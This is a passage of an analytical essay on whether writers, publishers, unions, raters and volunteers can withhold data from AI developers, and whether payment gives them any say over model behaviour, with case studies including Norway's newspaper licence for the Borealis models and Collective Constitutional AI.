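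It is even harder for contributors to affect models that have already learned from their text. In an essay published by Northwestern University (2021), researchers who work on data strikes call for laws that would make companies remove deleted data from their models. There is some precedent for this, as the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures in 2021. But Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy only its pirated files, not its models.

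A novelist whose ten books are already in every large training dataset can withhold only future books. This is another reason for contributors to bargain over a continuing supply of new work rather than an archive.

### Organisations that bargain

Organisations that might coordinate a refusal range from small cooperatives to national industry bodies. None of those in the table is known to have won payment from a frontier developer for training.

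| Organisation | Members | What it can withhold | Money for AI training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDATA, Switzerland | Individuals with health data | Their records | None; members donate data to research | Untested against a large AI company |
| Te Hiku Media, New Zealand | Māori speakers who recorded their voices | The recordings | None from large developers | Other Māori speech is online |
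| DPCMO, Denmark | Nearly all Danish news publishers | Articles and archives | None from OpenAI or Google | Developers already have old articles |
| RSL Collective | About 1,500 media organisations | Web content | None; licence not active when last described | Members can still sell separately |
| Writers Guild of America | About 11,500 screenwriters | Future scripts | None under the 2023 contract | Studios own the scripts |

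MIDATA is a cooperative whose members decide which medical studies may use their data. It shows that individuals can share control of sensitive data, but its members want to help research and do not bargain over price. Data trusts, in which a trustee has a duty to act for the people who supply the data, are mostly still pilots.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, came closer to a real refusal. In 2018 it collected about 300 hours of speech from some 2,500 people in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition software and has refused to sell them to large technology companies. But the training data for Whisper, a speech recogniser OpenAI released in 2022, included 1,381 hours labelled as Māori. Controlling its own recordings did not enable Te Hiku to keep the language out of OpenAI's model.

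The Danish publishers' organisation, DPCMO, is probably the best test of a united refusal. According to the Reuters Institute, it includes the public broadcaster and private outlets, and no Danish news organisation has signed its own deal with OpenAI. There is also far less text in Danish than in English to replace the withheld articles. DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the snippets they show in results, but it still disagrees with Google about the price.

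But DPCMO has no agreement with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, says neither OpenAI nor Google's Gemini team disputes having trained on Danish articles. Several technology companies declined mediation or arbitration, and DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026. Danish publishers avoided undercutting one another, but they still couldn't get OpenAI to pay for articles it already had.

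The RSL Collective, set up in September 2025, gives its members more freedom. (The same non-profit runs the RSL standard, a file listing a website's terms and prices for bots.) Members can opt out of individual licences and withdraw particular content at any time. This makes joining less risky, but a developer could still offer the most valuable members better individual deals.

Contributors who can't effectively withhold their data can sometimes win in court instead. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them. GEMA won without having to keep the songs off the web, which would have been impossible.

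### What unions have won

Unions can make a more familiar threat, which is to withhold future work. The Writers Guild of America went on strike against Hollywood studios for 148 days in 2023. Under its contract, studios cannot treat AI output as a writer's work or require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated. The two sides did not agree on AI training, but the guild reserved the right to argue that training on members' scripts breaks the contract or the law.

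The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days that year. Its contract required studios to get an actor's consent and pay the actor before making a digital replica of them. Studios also had to notify the union and bargain when they wanted to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of a human. But the contract set no fee for training models on existing recordings. Both contracts ran out in 2026, the writers' on May 1 and the actors' on June 30, which allowed the unions to raise the question again.

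The strikes protected future jobs better than past work, partly because the studios usually own the copyright to that work. In 2024 The Atlantic reported that AI companies had trained on subtitles from tens of thousands of films and television episodes. The Writers Guild could only urge the studios to take legal action.

People who rate and write training data to order can also threaten to withhold future work. Early in 2023, thousands of people who rated Google's search results for the contractor Appen won a pay rise from about $10 an hour to at least $14 after a campaign with the Alphabet Workers Union. A year later, Google ended its contract with Appen. Nothing shows that the campaign was the reason, but a company that hires through contractors can easily switch contractors.

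### Volunteers and the sites that host them

Volunteers who post on large websites have usually given up the legal right to withhold their work before any AI company asks for it. In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced a deal to supply its content to OpenAI. Some users deleted or defaced their best answers in protest. Moderators restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. Everyone who posts on the site agrees to an irrevocable licence, so users couldn't take their answers back.

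Withholding future work had gone better. In June 2023 many of the site's volunteer moderators went on strike, mainly because the company had restricted their power to remove AI-generated answers. They also objected when it stopped publishing free copies of the site's data. After about two months the company agreed to a new policy on AI-generated answers and promised to keep the data available. In 2024, however, it began asking people who downloaded the data to agree not to use it to train language models.

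Reddit's moderators had less success. In June 2023 they closed more than 8,000 communities to protest against new charges for software that reads Reddit's data. The company said AI developers should no longer get that data for free, but the charges also forced popular apps for reading the site to close. Reddit threatened to replace moderators who kept their communities closed, and most reopened with the prices unchanged. Google licensed Reddit's data within a year. When Reddit sold shares to the public in March 2024, it let some users and moderators buy shares at the initial price but gave them no part of the licence fees.

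Wikipedia's editors let anyone reuse their articles, including AI companies. The Wikimedia Foundation charges large companies for a fast, reliable feed, not for permission to use the articles. The editors have no legal way to stop developers from using the articles, but they have considerable influence over the foundation, which paused a trial of AI-written summaries in June 2025 after editors objected.

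Wikipedia's free licence also makes it easier for volunteers to leave. In 2002 many Spanish-speaking editors feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising, so they copied its articles to a new site and continued working there. Wikipedia has never introduced advertising. Reddit's users can't easily take their work elsewhere, because they have no practical way to move a whole community's posts.

Platforms can also change their terms later. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* describes companies revising their terms of service so that people must allow training to keep using a product. A person who objects can leave but will probably lose contacts and years of posts, while the company loses almost nothing.

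### Members who sell separately

An organisation of contributors can fail if its most valuable members leave. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that publishers including The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde blocked several AI crawlers but allowed OpenAI's, reflecting licensing agreements. Each publisher could refuse OpenAI's competitors while still supplying OpenAI, the biggest customer.

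Suppose 20 publishers could get $100 million together, and the two largest could each get $15 million alone. An equal split would give them only $5 million each. The group could offer each of them $16 million, leaving a little under $4 million for each of the other 18. But once the others see that size determines the shares, the medium-sized ones will start asking what they could get alone. Any organisation that wants to keep its large members will therefore struggle to pay everyone equally.

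### Competition law

Competitors who jointly set a price or refuse to sell may be breaking the law. American law exempts employees who bargain through unions, which is why screenwriters can strike together. Novelists, photographers and newspapers are normally independent businesses, so they don't get the same protection. Vincent and colleagues suggest that contributors could ask competition authorities for assurances, and that American states might be able to protect some groups from federal competition law.

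Legal permission to license work collectively can come with conditions, as it has in music. ASCAP and BMI, which license songs for public performance, have operated under court-supervised agreements with the US government since 1941. They can sell one licence covering all their members' songs, but they must offer a licence to anyone who asks, and a court can set the fee if the two sides disagree. In 1979 the US Supreme Court held that such a licence wasn't automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because songwriters remained free to license their own songs.

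A data collective under similar rules could save a lot of paperwork, but it couldn't threaten to withhold its members' work. If members could also sell separately, a developer could bypass the collective. Since 2021, Australia has similarly let small businesses bargain together without asking for permission, but the exemption doesn't cover collective boycotts.

### When an organisation wants something different

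Organisations can also have different interests from the people they represent. If a collecting body keeps 10 percent of what it collects, it will earn $2 million from a $20 million licence and nothing from a refusal. The remaining $18 million would give each of 400,000 members $45. Many members might prefer to keep their work out of the model, but the body's staff would have good reason to recommend the deal.

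The members of a collective may not be the contributors themselves. The RSL Collective, for example, includes Reddit but not the users who write its posts. If the collective refused an offer on Reddit's behalf, those users would have no vote in the decision. If it accepted, Reddit would decide whether to share the money with them.

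## Whether payment gives contributors a say over model behaviour

Even a united organisation that won a good price might gain no influence over the model its members helped to train. A contract can give contributors money, a veto over the use of their work, limits on how people use the model, or a voice in how it behaves, and it can include any of these without the others. Suppose a group of nurses sells a developer 10,000 written answers to medical questions. Besides the money, a veto would let the nurses keep their answers out of the next model. Limits on use would let them stop an insurer from using the model to reject claims. A voice in its behaviour would let them help decide when the model should tell somebody to go to hospital.

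### Norway's agreement with its newspapers

The best evidence comes from Norway, because the contract is public. On 19 December 2025, the National Library of Norway signed the *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* with Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers. The agreement lets the Library train language models on newspaper text that is at least a year old. Kopinor signed for 23 organisations, including groups of composers and photographers, but the agreement excludes pictures, magazines and the specialised press. The government had told the Library to build Norwegian models and try to negotiate with rightsholders, according to the Library's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025* (2026).

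#### Money

The Library pays NOK 45 million (about $4.5 million) a year, rising with inflation. Newspapers keep half and pass the rest to the journalists who write for them, according to Greger (2026), in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*. Journalists at each paper split their share equally, whether or not they belong to a union. A typical payment will be NOK 2,000 to 4,000, and some journalists will get up to NOK 10,000. Photographers get nothing, because the models learn only from text. Dag Idar Tryggestad, who leads the journalists' union, told Greger that dividing the money more individually would have required staff just to administer it.

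This is a better result for writers than most commercial deals, few of which share any revenue with them. But the payments don't depend on how the models behave, and they don't give writers a vote.

#### A veto over future training

Rightsholders can withdraw their works at any time, but only from future training. Every three months they can also give the Library a list of articles to remove from its training data, such as those that are defamatory or invade somebody's privacy. The agreement gives the right of withdrawal to "affected rightsholders" but also refers to exclusions that members of the newspapers' trade association have assessed, so a reporter who objected to the training would probably have to persuade her employer.

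Either side can end the agreement, normally from January 2028 at the earliest, but models that the Library has already released will stay available.

A mass withdrawal would be more serious, because the Library agreed to the terms assuming that the remaining newspapers would be representative in volume, language, genre and period. If several large papers left, the Library could demand new terms or end the agreement at once. That gives the publishers some bargaining power, but using it could cost them the NOK 45 million.

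#### Limits on use

The agreement bars specialised models that can deliver media and news services. The National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026) sets further limits for everyone who uses the released models. Users must not deliberately recreate training data, or use the names of the Library, authors or publishers to promote a product without permission. They also must not offer a service whose primary purpose is to replace access to the licensed newspapers, unless they have a separate agreement with the copyright holders. Anyone who builds on a model, or trains a new model on its answers to imitate it, must pass these limits on to their own users.

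Publishers that keep their work in the agreement are exempt from the ban on replacement services. Aftenposten, a large Oslo newspaper, could use the Library's model to run a chatbot that summarises the news. A start-up in Bergen would need its own deals with publishers to do the same. Read literally, the exemption would let one newspaper summarise a competitor's stories, although copyright law would still restrict copying. A publisher that used its veto to withdraw its work would lose the exemption.

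These limits protect newspapers from competition and have little to do with how a model treats its users. The National Library of Norway's *FAQ on the model license* (2026) describes them as protection for the training material's rights holders. A charity that used the model to offer free summaries of the local paper would break the licence. The licence would still allow a political party to write misleading but legal leaflets with it.

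#### A voice

Rightsholders have very little say over the models' behaviour. The Library alone decides which publications to use for each model, and rightsholders gain no ownership of the results. They meet the Library regularly to discuss how the agreement is working and whether new technology requires changes, but the meetings give them no vote on a model's rules.

One clause might give rightsholders more say. The Library must not train models in a way that conflicts with their "moral and economic interests", and either side can take an unresolved dispute to arbitration. If a model kept attributing invented quotations to real journalists, a publisher could argue that this harmed its moral interests. The same argument would be hard to make about a model that gave bad medical advice.

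In May 2026 the National Library of Norway (2026) released Borealis, a family of models with up to 27 billion weights. The Library's developers set the models' behaviour themselves, by writing a standing instruction and training the models to act as though they had received it. They started from Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. The agreement does not cover anything a base model learned before the Library began its own training, so Norwegian publishers have no say over what Google did.

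### How much the limits restrain users

Limits attached to data have little effect if a model works nearly as well without that data. The Library released Borealis in two versions. The full version included about 10,000 tasks that used newspaper material and required the model to write a headline or an opening paragraph. The open version left out those tasks, so the newspaper limits don't apply to it. The full models did slightly better on some tests, so anyone who dislikes the limits could use the open version and lose very little.

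That may change. The Library launched newer models in August, and their developers used the licensed newspapers in both pretraining and fine-tuning, according to *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) by Sigma2, which runs Norway's public supercomputers. If the newspapers make these models much better, more people will accept the limits to get them. But in the Mímir experiment, publishers' works added almost nothing to a model that had already learned from a large collection of other text, as Gemma has.

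Enforcement is also difficult. The Library has to look for breaches, warn offenders and then end their licence, and rightsholders can also take action. But people can run the smaller models privately. In *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*, the commentator Nygård-Hansen (2026) describes running one on a MacBook Air. The Library could probably spot a public website that replaced a newspaper, but it would have trouble detecting someone extracting training data at home.

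### Why a frontier developer might refuse these terms

The agreement shows that a public buyer will pay for text and accept limits on its use, even when it gives the resulting models away. Other national libraries could use its terms as a template, especially in countries whose languages have few speakers. The NOK 45 million fee would not deter a frontier developer, since it is less than a tenth of what OpenAI pays News Corp in a year.

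The Norwegian licence's limits might be harder for frontier developers to accept than for the Library, which doesn't sell news or advertising and so loses no business by agreeing not to compete with newspapers. OpenAI and Google answer questions about the news every day. A general chatbot might still comply, because the licence prohibits only services whose primary purpose is to replace the press, but a dedicated news product would not. A frontier developer also buys data from dozens of sellers. If each one set different limits, the developer would have to build a product that satisfied all of them or train separate models, so it would have a strong incentive to buy from the sellers who set the fewest conditions.

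The Library also had less choice about paying, because it is a state institution and the government had told it to seek an agreement with rightsholders. Developers that expect to win in court have no such instruction, and Danish publishers have found that staying united was not enough to get a deal with OpenAI.

A public buyer can lose interest, too. The Norwegian government's 2027 budget, presented on 7 October, funds the second year of the newspaper agreement but includes no money for the agreement on books that Kopinor and the Library have finished negotiating. Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026; roughly, "half done is not well done"), an open letter to the culture minister, complains that the government has stopped its own project midway. Its writers represent the people who would receive the money, so their annoyance is understandable.

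### What commercial sellers get besides money

Commercial contracts give large owners some control over which works they sell. News Corp, for example, left HarperCollins and its business-information service, Factiva, out of its deal with OpenAI, according to Rob Kelly's review of 44 deals, *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* (Media and the Machine).

The terms that come closest to regulating behaviour concern how a chatbot displays articles. The Washington Post's agreement with OpenAI provides for summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT's answers to relevant questions. Other publishers have secured logos or credit for their work. These terms affect what users see mostly when the chatbot fetches an article, and they don't govern other behaviour, such as whether it flatters users or helps them write a threatening letter.

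Some sellers also get reports on how often a chatbot uses their articles, or credits to spend on the buyer's products. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe News Corp's credits as substantial. Credits could make a publisher less willing to criticise the AI company, because the publisher comes to depend on that company's tools as well as its money. The Associated Press reportedly has a clause that lets it reset its terms with OpenAI if another publisher gets a better deal. The clause helps it get a fair price, but if a competitor won some control over model behaviour, a publisher could use a similar clause to claim the same control.

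Media and the Machine also reports that Time, Axios and The Atlantic help shape AI tools through early access and joint projects. This may be the closest that any of these publishers has come to having a say over model behaviour. But a newsroom that tests a new research tool can usually only make suggestions, and it will mostly suggest improvements that help newsrooms.

None of the terms on Kelly's list governs a model's general behaviour. But most of the contracts are secret, so Kelly relied on announcements, earnings calls and press reports, and Jia and colleagues could not find even a price for most of the deals they studied. A contract could therefore include a clause on behaviour that only the two companies know about. Publishers have been quick to announce the links and logos they have won, though, and would probably also announce a promise about how ChatGPT behaves, since it would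 be bigger news.

Smaller buyers may offer more control. ProRata, the search company that splits its revenue with publishers, has an agreement with DPCMO, the Danish publishers' organisation. The financial details are also secret, but *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* reports that publishers decide which content ProRata can use and that ProRata's answers credit them. A small company that needs publishers' goodwill has more reason to accept these terms than one that already has their old articles.

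### Whether the choice of raters matters

People who rate a model's answers during post-training affect its behaviour much more directly than newspapers do. If people prefer different answers, the choice of raters could matter a great deal.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 models. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged them to bring up their values and controversial subjects. Participants saw up to four answers to their first message and scored each from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidance on what counted as a good answer.

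The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Counting only participants in Africa moved Mistral 7B up seven places, and counting only those in Asia moved Llama 7B down seven. Some of this variation was chance, because even random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. In the American sample, models chosen by 100 white participants suited the population as a whole slightly better than those chosen by a representative group of 100, but they suited non-white participants less well. Americans picked even the most popular model at most 45 percent of the time when it was shown alongside three others chosen at random.

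These results concern the choice between finished models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different people's ratings. They collected 27,375 ratings of answers to questions involving gender from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They then trained seven small models on the ratings of one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared.

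Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on white participants' ratings scored nearly 5 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers that were 3.5 points less toxic than those of models trained on men's ratings.

Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, scored the answers. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time, but they may not match how Black or conservative participants would judge emotional awareness. The experiment is therefore good evidence that raters change a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that one group's ratings improve it.

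#### The developer's choices matter more

Ali and colleagues also varied the way they collected and used the ratings. The table shows how much each choice changed toxicity.

| Choice | Comparison | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates | Women or men | 3.5 points |
| Rating scale | Five options or two | 4.4 points |
| Handling disagreement | Keep every rating or take a majority vote | 8.4 points |
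| Training method | Two common algorithms, DPO or GRPO | 13.9 points |
| Handling disagreement | Keep every rating or use only unanimous ones | 20.3 points |

Raters disagreed on 85 percent of the answers, so the rule for handling disagreement affected most of the data. If 30 out of 100 people find an answer insulting, a majority vote records it as harmless, while an average preserves some of their objection. The developer chooses the rule, and the raters may never learn which one.

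Keeping only unanimous ratings also throws away most of the data, which could explain much of the 20-point difference. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the ratings reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping them all, even though averaging leaves only one score per answer.

Raters also choose only from the answers that the developer provides. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that standard training methods learned different groups' values poorly from the PRISM data because the models' answers were too similar. According to Ali and colleagues' summary of the research, the preferences of 21 leading models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. If all four answers to a question about caring for elderly parents assume that the parents should live alone, a rater who disagrees can give them all low scores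 but can't teach the model what she would have preferred.

Some evidence suggests that these differences between groups matter less on other questions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people judged which of two actions a model should take in everyday situations. Their support for the traits behind those actions, such as assertiveness or empathy, was similar across all the demographic groups recorded, though the researchers recommend testing a wider range of cultures. The choice of raters probably matters most on contested subjects, and much less on questions such as whether a recipe is clear.

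#### Pay without a right to decide

Paid raters usually have less freedom than the volunteers and survey participants in these studies. Kirk and colleagues point out that raters often follow narrow instructions from technology companies about which outputs are preferable. Suppose a developer's marking scheme deducts points whenever a model tells a user to see a doctor about a mild symptom. A nurse who thinks the advice is sensible still has to deduct the points, or the developer can discard her ratings or stop hiring her. Paying her more would not change the marking scheme she has to follow.

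A contributor who follows a marking scheme still has some influence over the model, because no scheme covers everything. Two nurses following the same scheme may disagree about whether an answer is kind, and both of their judgements will influence the model. But the developer can add instructions to cover such cases whenever it dislikes the result.

Recruiting a wider range of raters doesn't require much money either. The 1,500 participants in PRISM were paid £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, or less than £16,000 in total. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) has since recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States at the same rate to compare 28 models. A frontier developer could afford a panel of that size every week. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that companies often hire raters in poorer countries instead, and it recruited 400 people,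 mostly from Africa, to imitate the practice. Raters hired this way may shape a model that mostly serves people elsewhere, but they don't decide its purpose. Kirk and colleagues call participation "thin" even in PRISM, their own project, because the people whose feedback makes models succeed rarely share in the profits.

### Letting the public write the rules

Some developers train models on written principles as well as ratings. In a method called Constitutional AI, the developer writes a list of principles, and a model uses them to judge and improve answers during training. Developers can therefore ask the public for the principles directly.

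In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, chose a sample that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers did not simply take the most popular statements. Software divided participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities:

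score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B).

A statement with 86 percent support in both groups scores 0.74, while one with 95 percent support in one group and 50 percent in the other scores 0.475. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would have become a rule.

The researchers then trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested, such as age and religion, and did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked about contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively where the other model refused to answer. A representative group of people can therefore write workable rules for a model, and the resulting model need not be worse than one trained on the company's rules.

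#### What the company still decided

The researchers made many of the important choices themselves. They decided that the relevant public was American and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. They wrote 21 opening statements to show participants what a rule might look like. Moderation removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, leaving only 275. The researchers rejected the idea that the AI should report illegal activity, on the grounds that a chatbot couldn't report anything. That was reasonable at the time but would not be for a model that can send email.

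The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 because it gave the public's rules the same number of distinct ideas as Anthropic's, which was 95. With a lower cut-off, more divisive statements would have become rules. The researchers disclosed their choices and published the data, so other people can check how much each choice mattered. But the participants could not overrule any of the choices, and the process did not require Anthropic to use the public's rules in the models it sells.

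*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written rules are easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of hired raters. It also warns that collective rule-writing is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' scores gives some protection to a minority large enough to form its own group, but none to a minority of 20 people scattered among 1,002.

A rule also has to change the model's behaviour to be worth voting on. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well their model followed the public's principles, only signs that it had moved in the right direction. *C3AI* (2025) observed that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. Without such a test, participants can't tell whether the model follows the principles they voted for.

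The participants in this experiment had more say over a model's rules than Norway's newspapers do, and they didn't have to sell any text to get it. Huang and colleagues distinguish including people from letting them participate. People whose writing is in a training dataset are included, but they can't decide anything about the resulting system. Paying them would make their inclusion fairer, but it wouldn't give them a say in the system.

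A contract could both pay contributors and give them a say over model behaviour. A developer might give a contributors' collective 60 days to comment on a model's draft rules, or let its members elect part of a panel that has to approve them. The collective would also need a way to check the finished model and a remedy if the developer ignored the panel, such as the right to suspend its data supply. No public deal includes terms like these.

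### Rightsholders and the public

Some people would object that contributors have no right to speak for everyone else. A chatbot affects people who have never written anything a developer would pay for, including children, patients and people who can't read well. If selling data brought influence, News Corp would have far more than a forum user, who would have more than someone who never goes online.

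The Norwegian agreement supports this objection. Newspapers used their bargaining power to protect the newspaper business, as we would expect their trade association to do. Readers who can't afford a subscription might instead want a chatbot that summarises the local paper, which the licence forbids. People named in old crime reports might want those reports removed from the training data, but only rightsholders can put an article on the removal list.

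The interests of rightsholders and the public sometimes coincide. Newspapers and readers both benefit when a chatbot attributes quotations correctly and links to the original story. Specialists may also notice problems that a representative sample of the public would miss, as midwives probably would if a chatbot gave poor advice about labour. The case for giving contributors a voice is strongest on subjects they know well and much weaker on general questions, such as how a model should discuss abortion, where a novelist's opinion deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

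A collective could reduce the problem by giving each member one vote, no matter how much data they had sold. That would stop the largest sellers from controlling it, but non-members would still have no vote.

### Regulation and public ownership

Laws can protect people who have no data to sell. Even the National Library of Norway relies on them for most questions of conduct. Its licence requires users to obey the law, which under the library's guidance includes rules on discrimination, data protection and AI. These rules apply whether or not a developer has bought anything from contributors, and a public authority can penalise violations. By contrast, a newspaper contract binds only the parties and the people who accept the licence.

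Regulation works best when lawmakers can describe the behaviour they want to prevent. They can ban a chatbot from posing as a doctor, but would struggle to write a rule about how warmly it should treat a grieving teenager. They may also be too slow or too open to lobbying, as Vincent and colleagues warn. A collective of contributors with a renewable contract could ask for changes every year, as long as the developer still needed its data.

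A government can also influence a model's behaviour by owning it. Norwegian voters can in principle remove ministers who fund a model they dislike, whether or not they have written for a newspaper. But this control is indirect. The Library's staff wrote the instruction that shaped Borealis, and its announcement mentions no public vote on the wording. Public ownership could also let a government influence how its model answers questions about the government. An independent body of contributors with enforceable rights could help prevent this, but the Norwegian agreement doesn't create one.

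Publishing a model's weights gives people a different kind of control. A hospital can retrain Borealis to follow its own rules and run it on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. Nygård-Hansen sees this as a real gain in Norwegian control, but warns that an important part of the foundation still belongs to an American company. Wilfred Østgulen, the Library's IT director, said at the August launch that starting from Google's models was the only way to have a chance. The Norwegian models are also much smaller than frontier models, though Sigma2 expects them to do better in specialised Norwegian fields. A Norwegian who uses ChatGPT at work gains no influence over it from Borealis, unless Borealis becomes good enough for her employer to switch.
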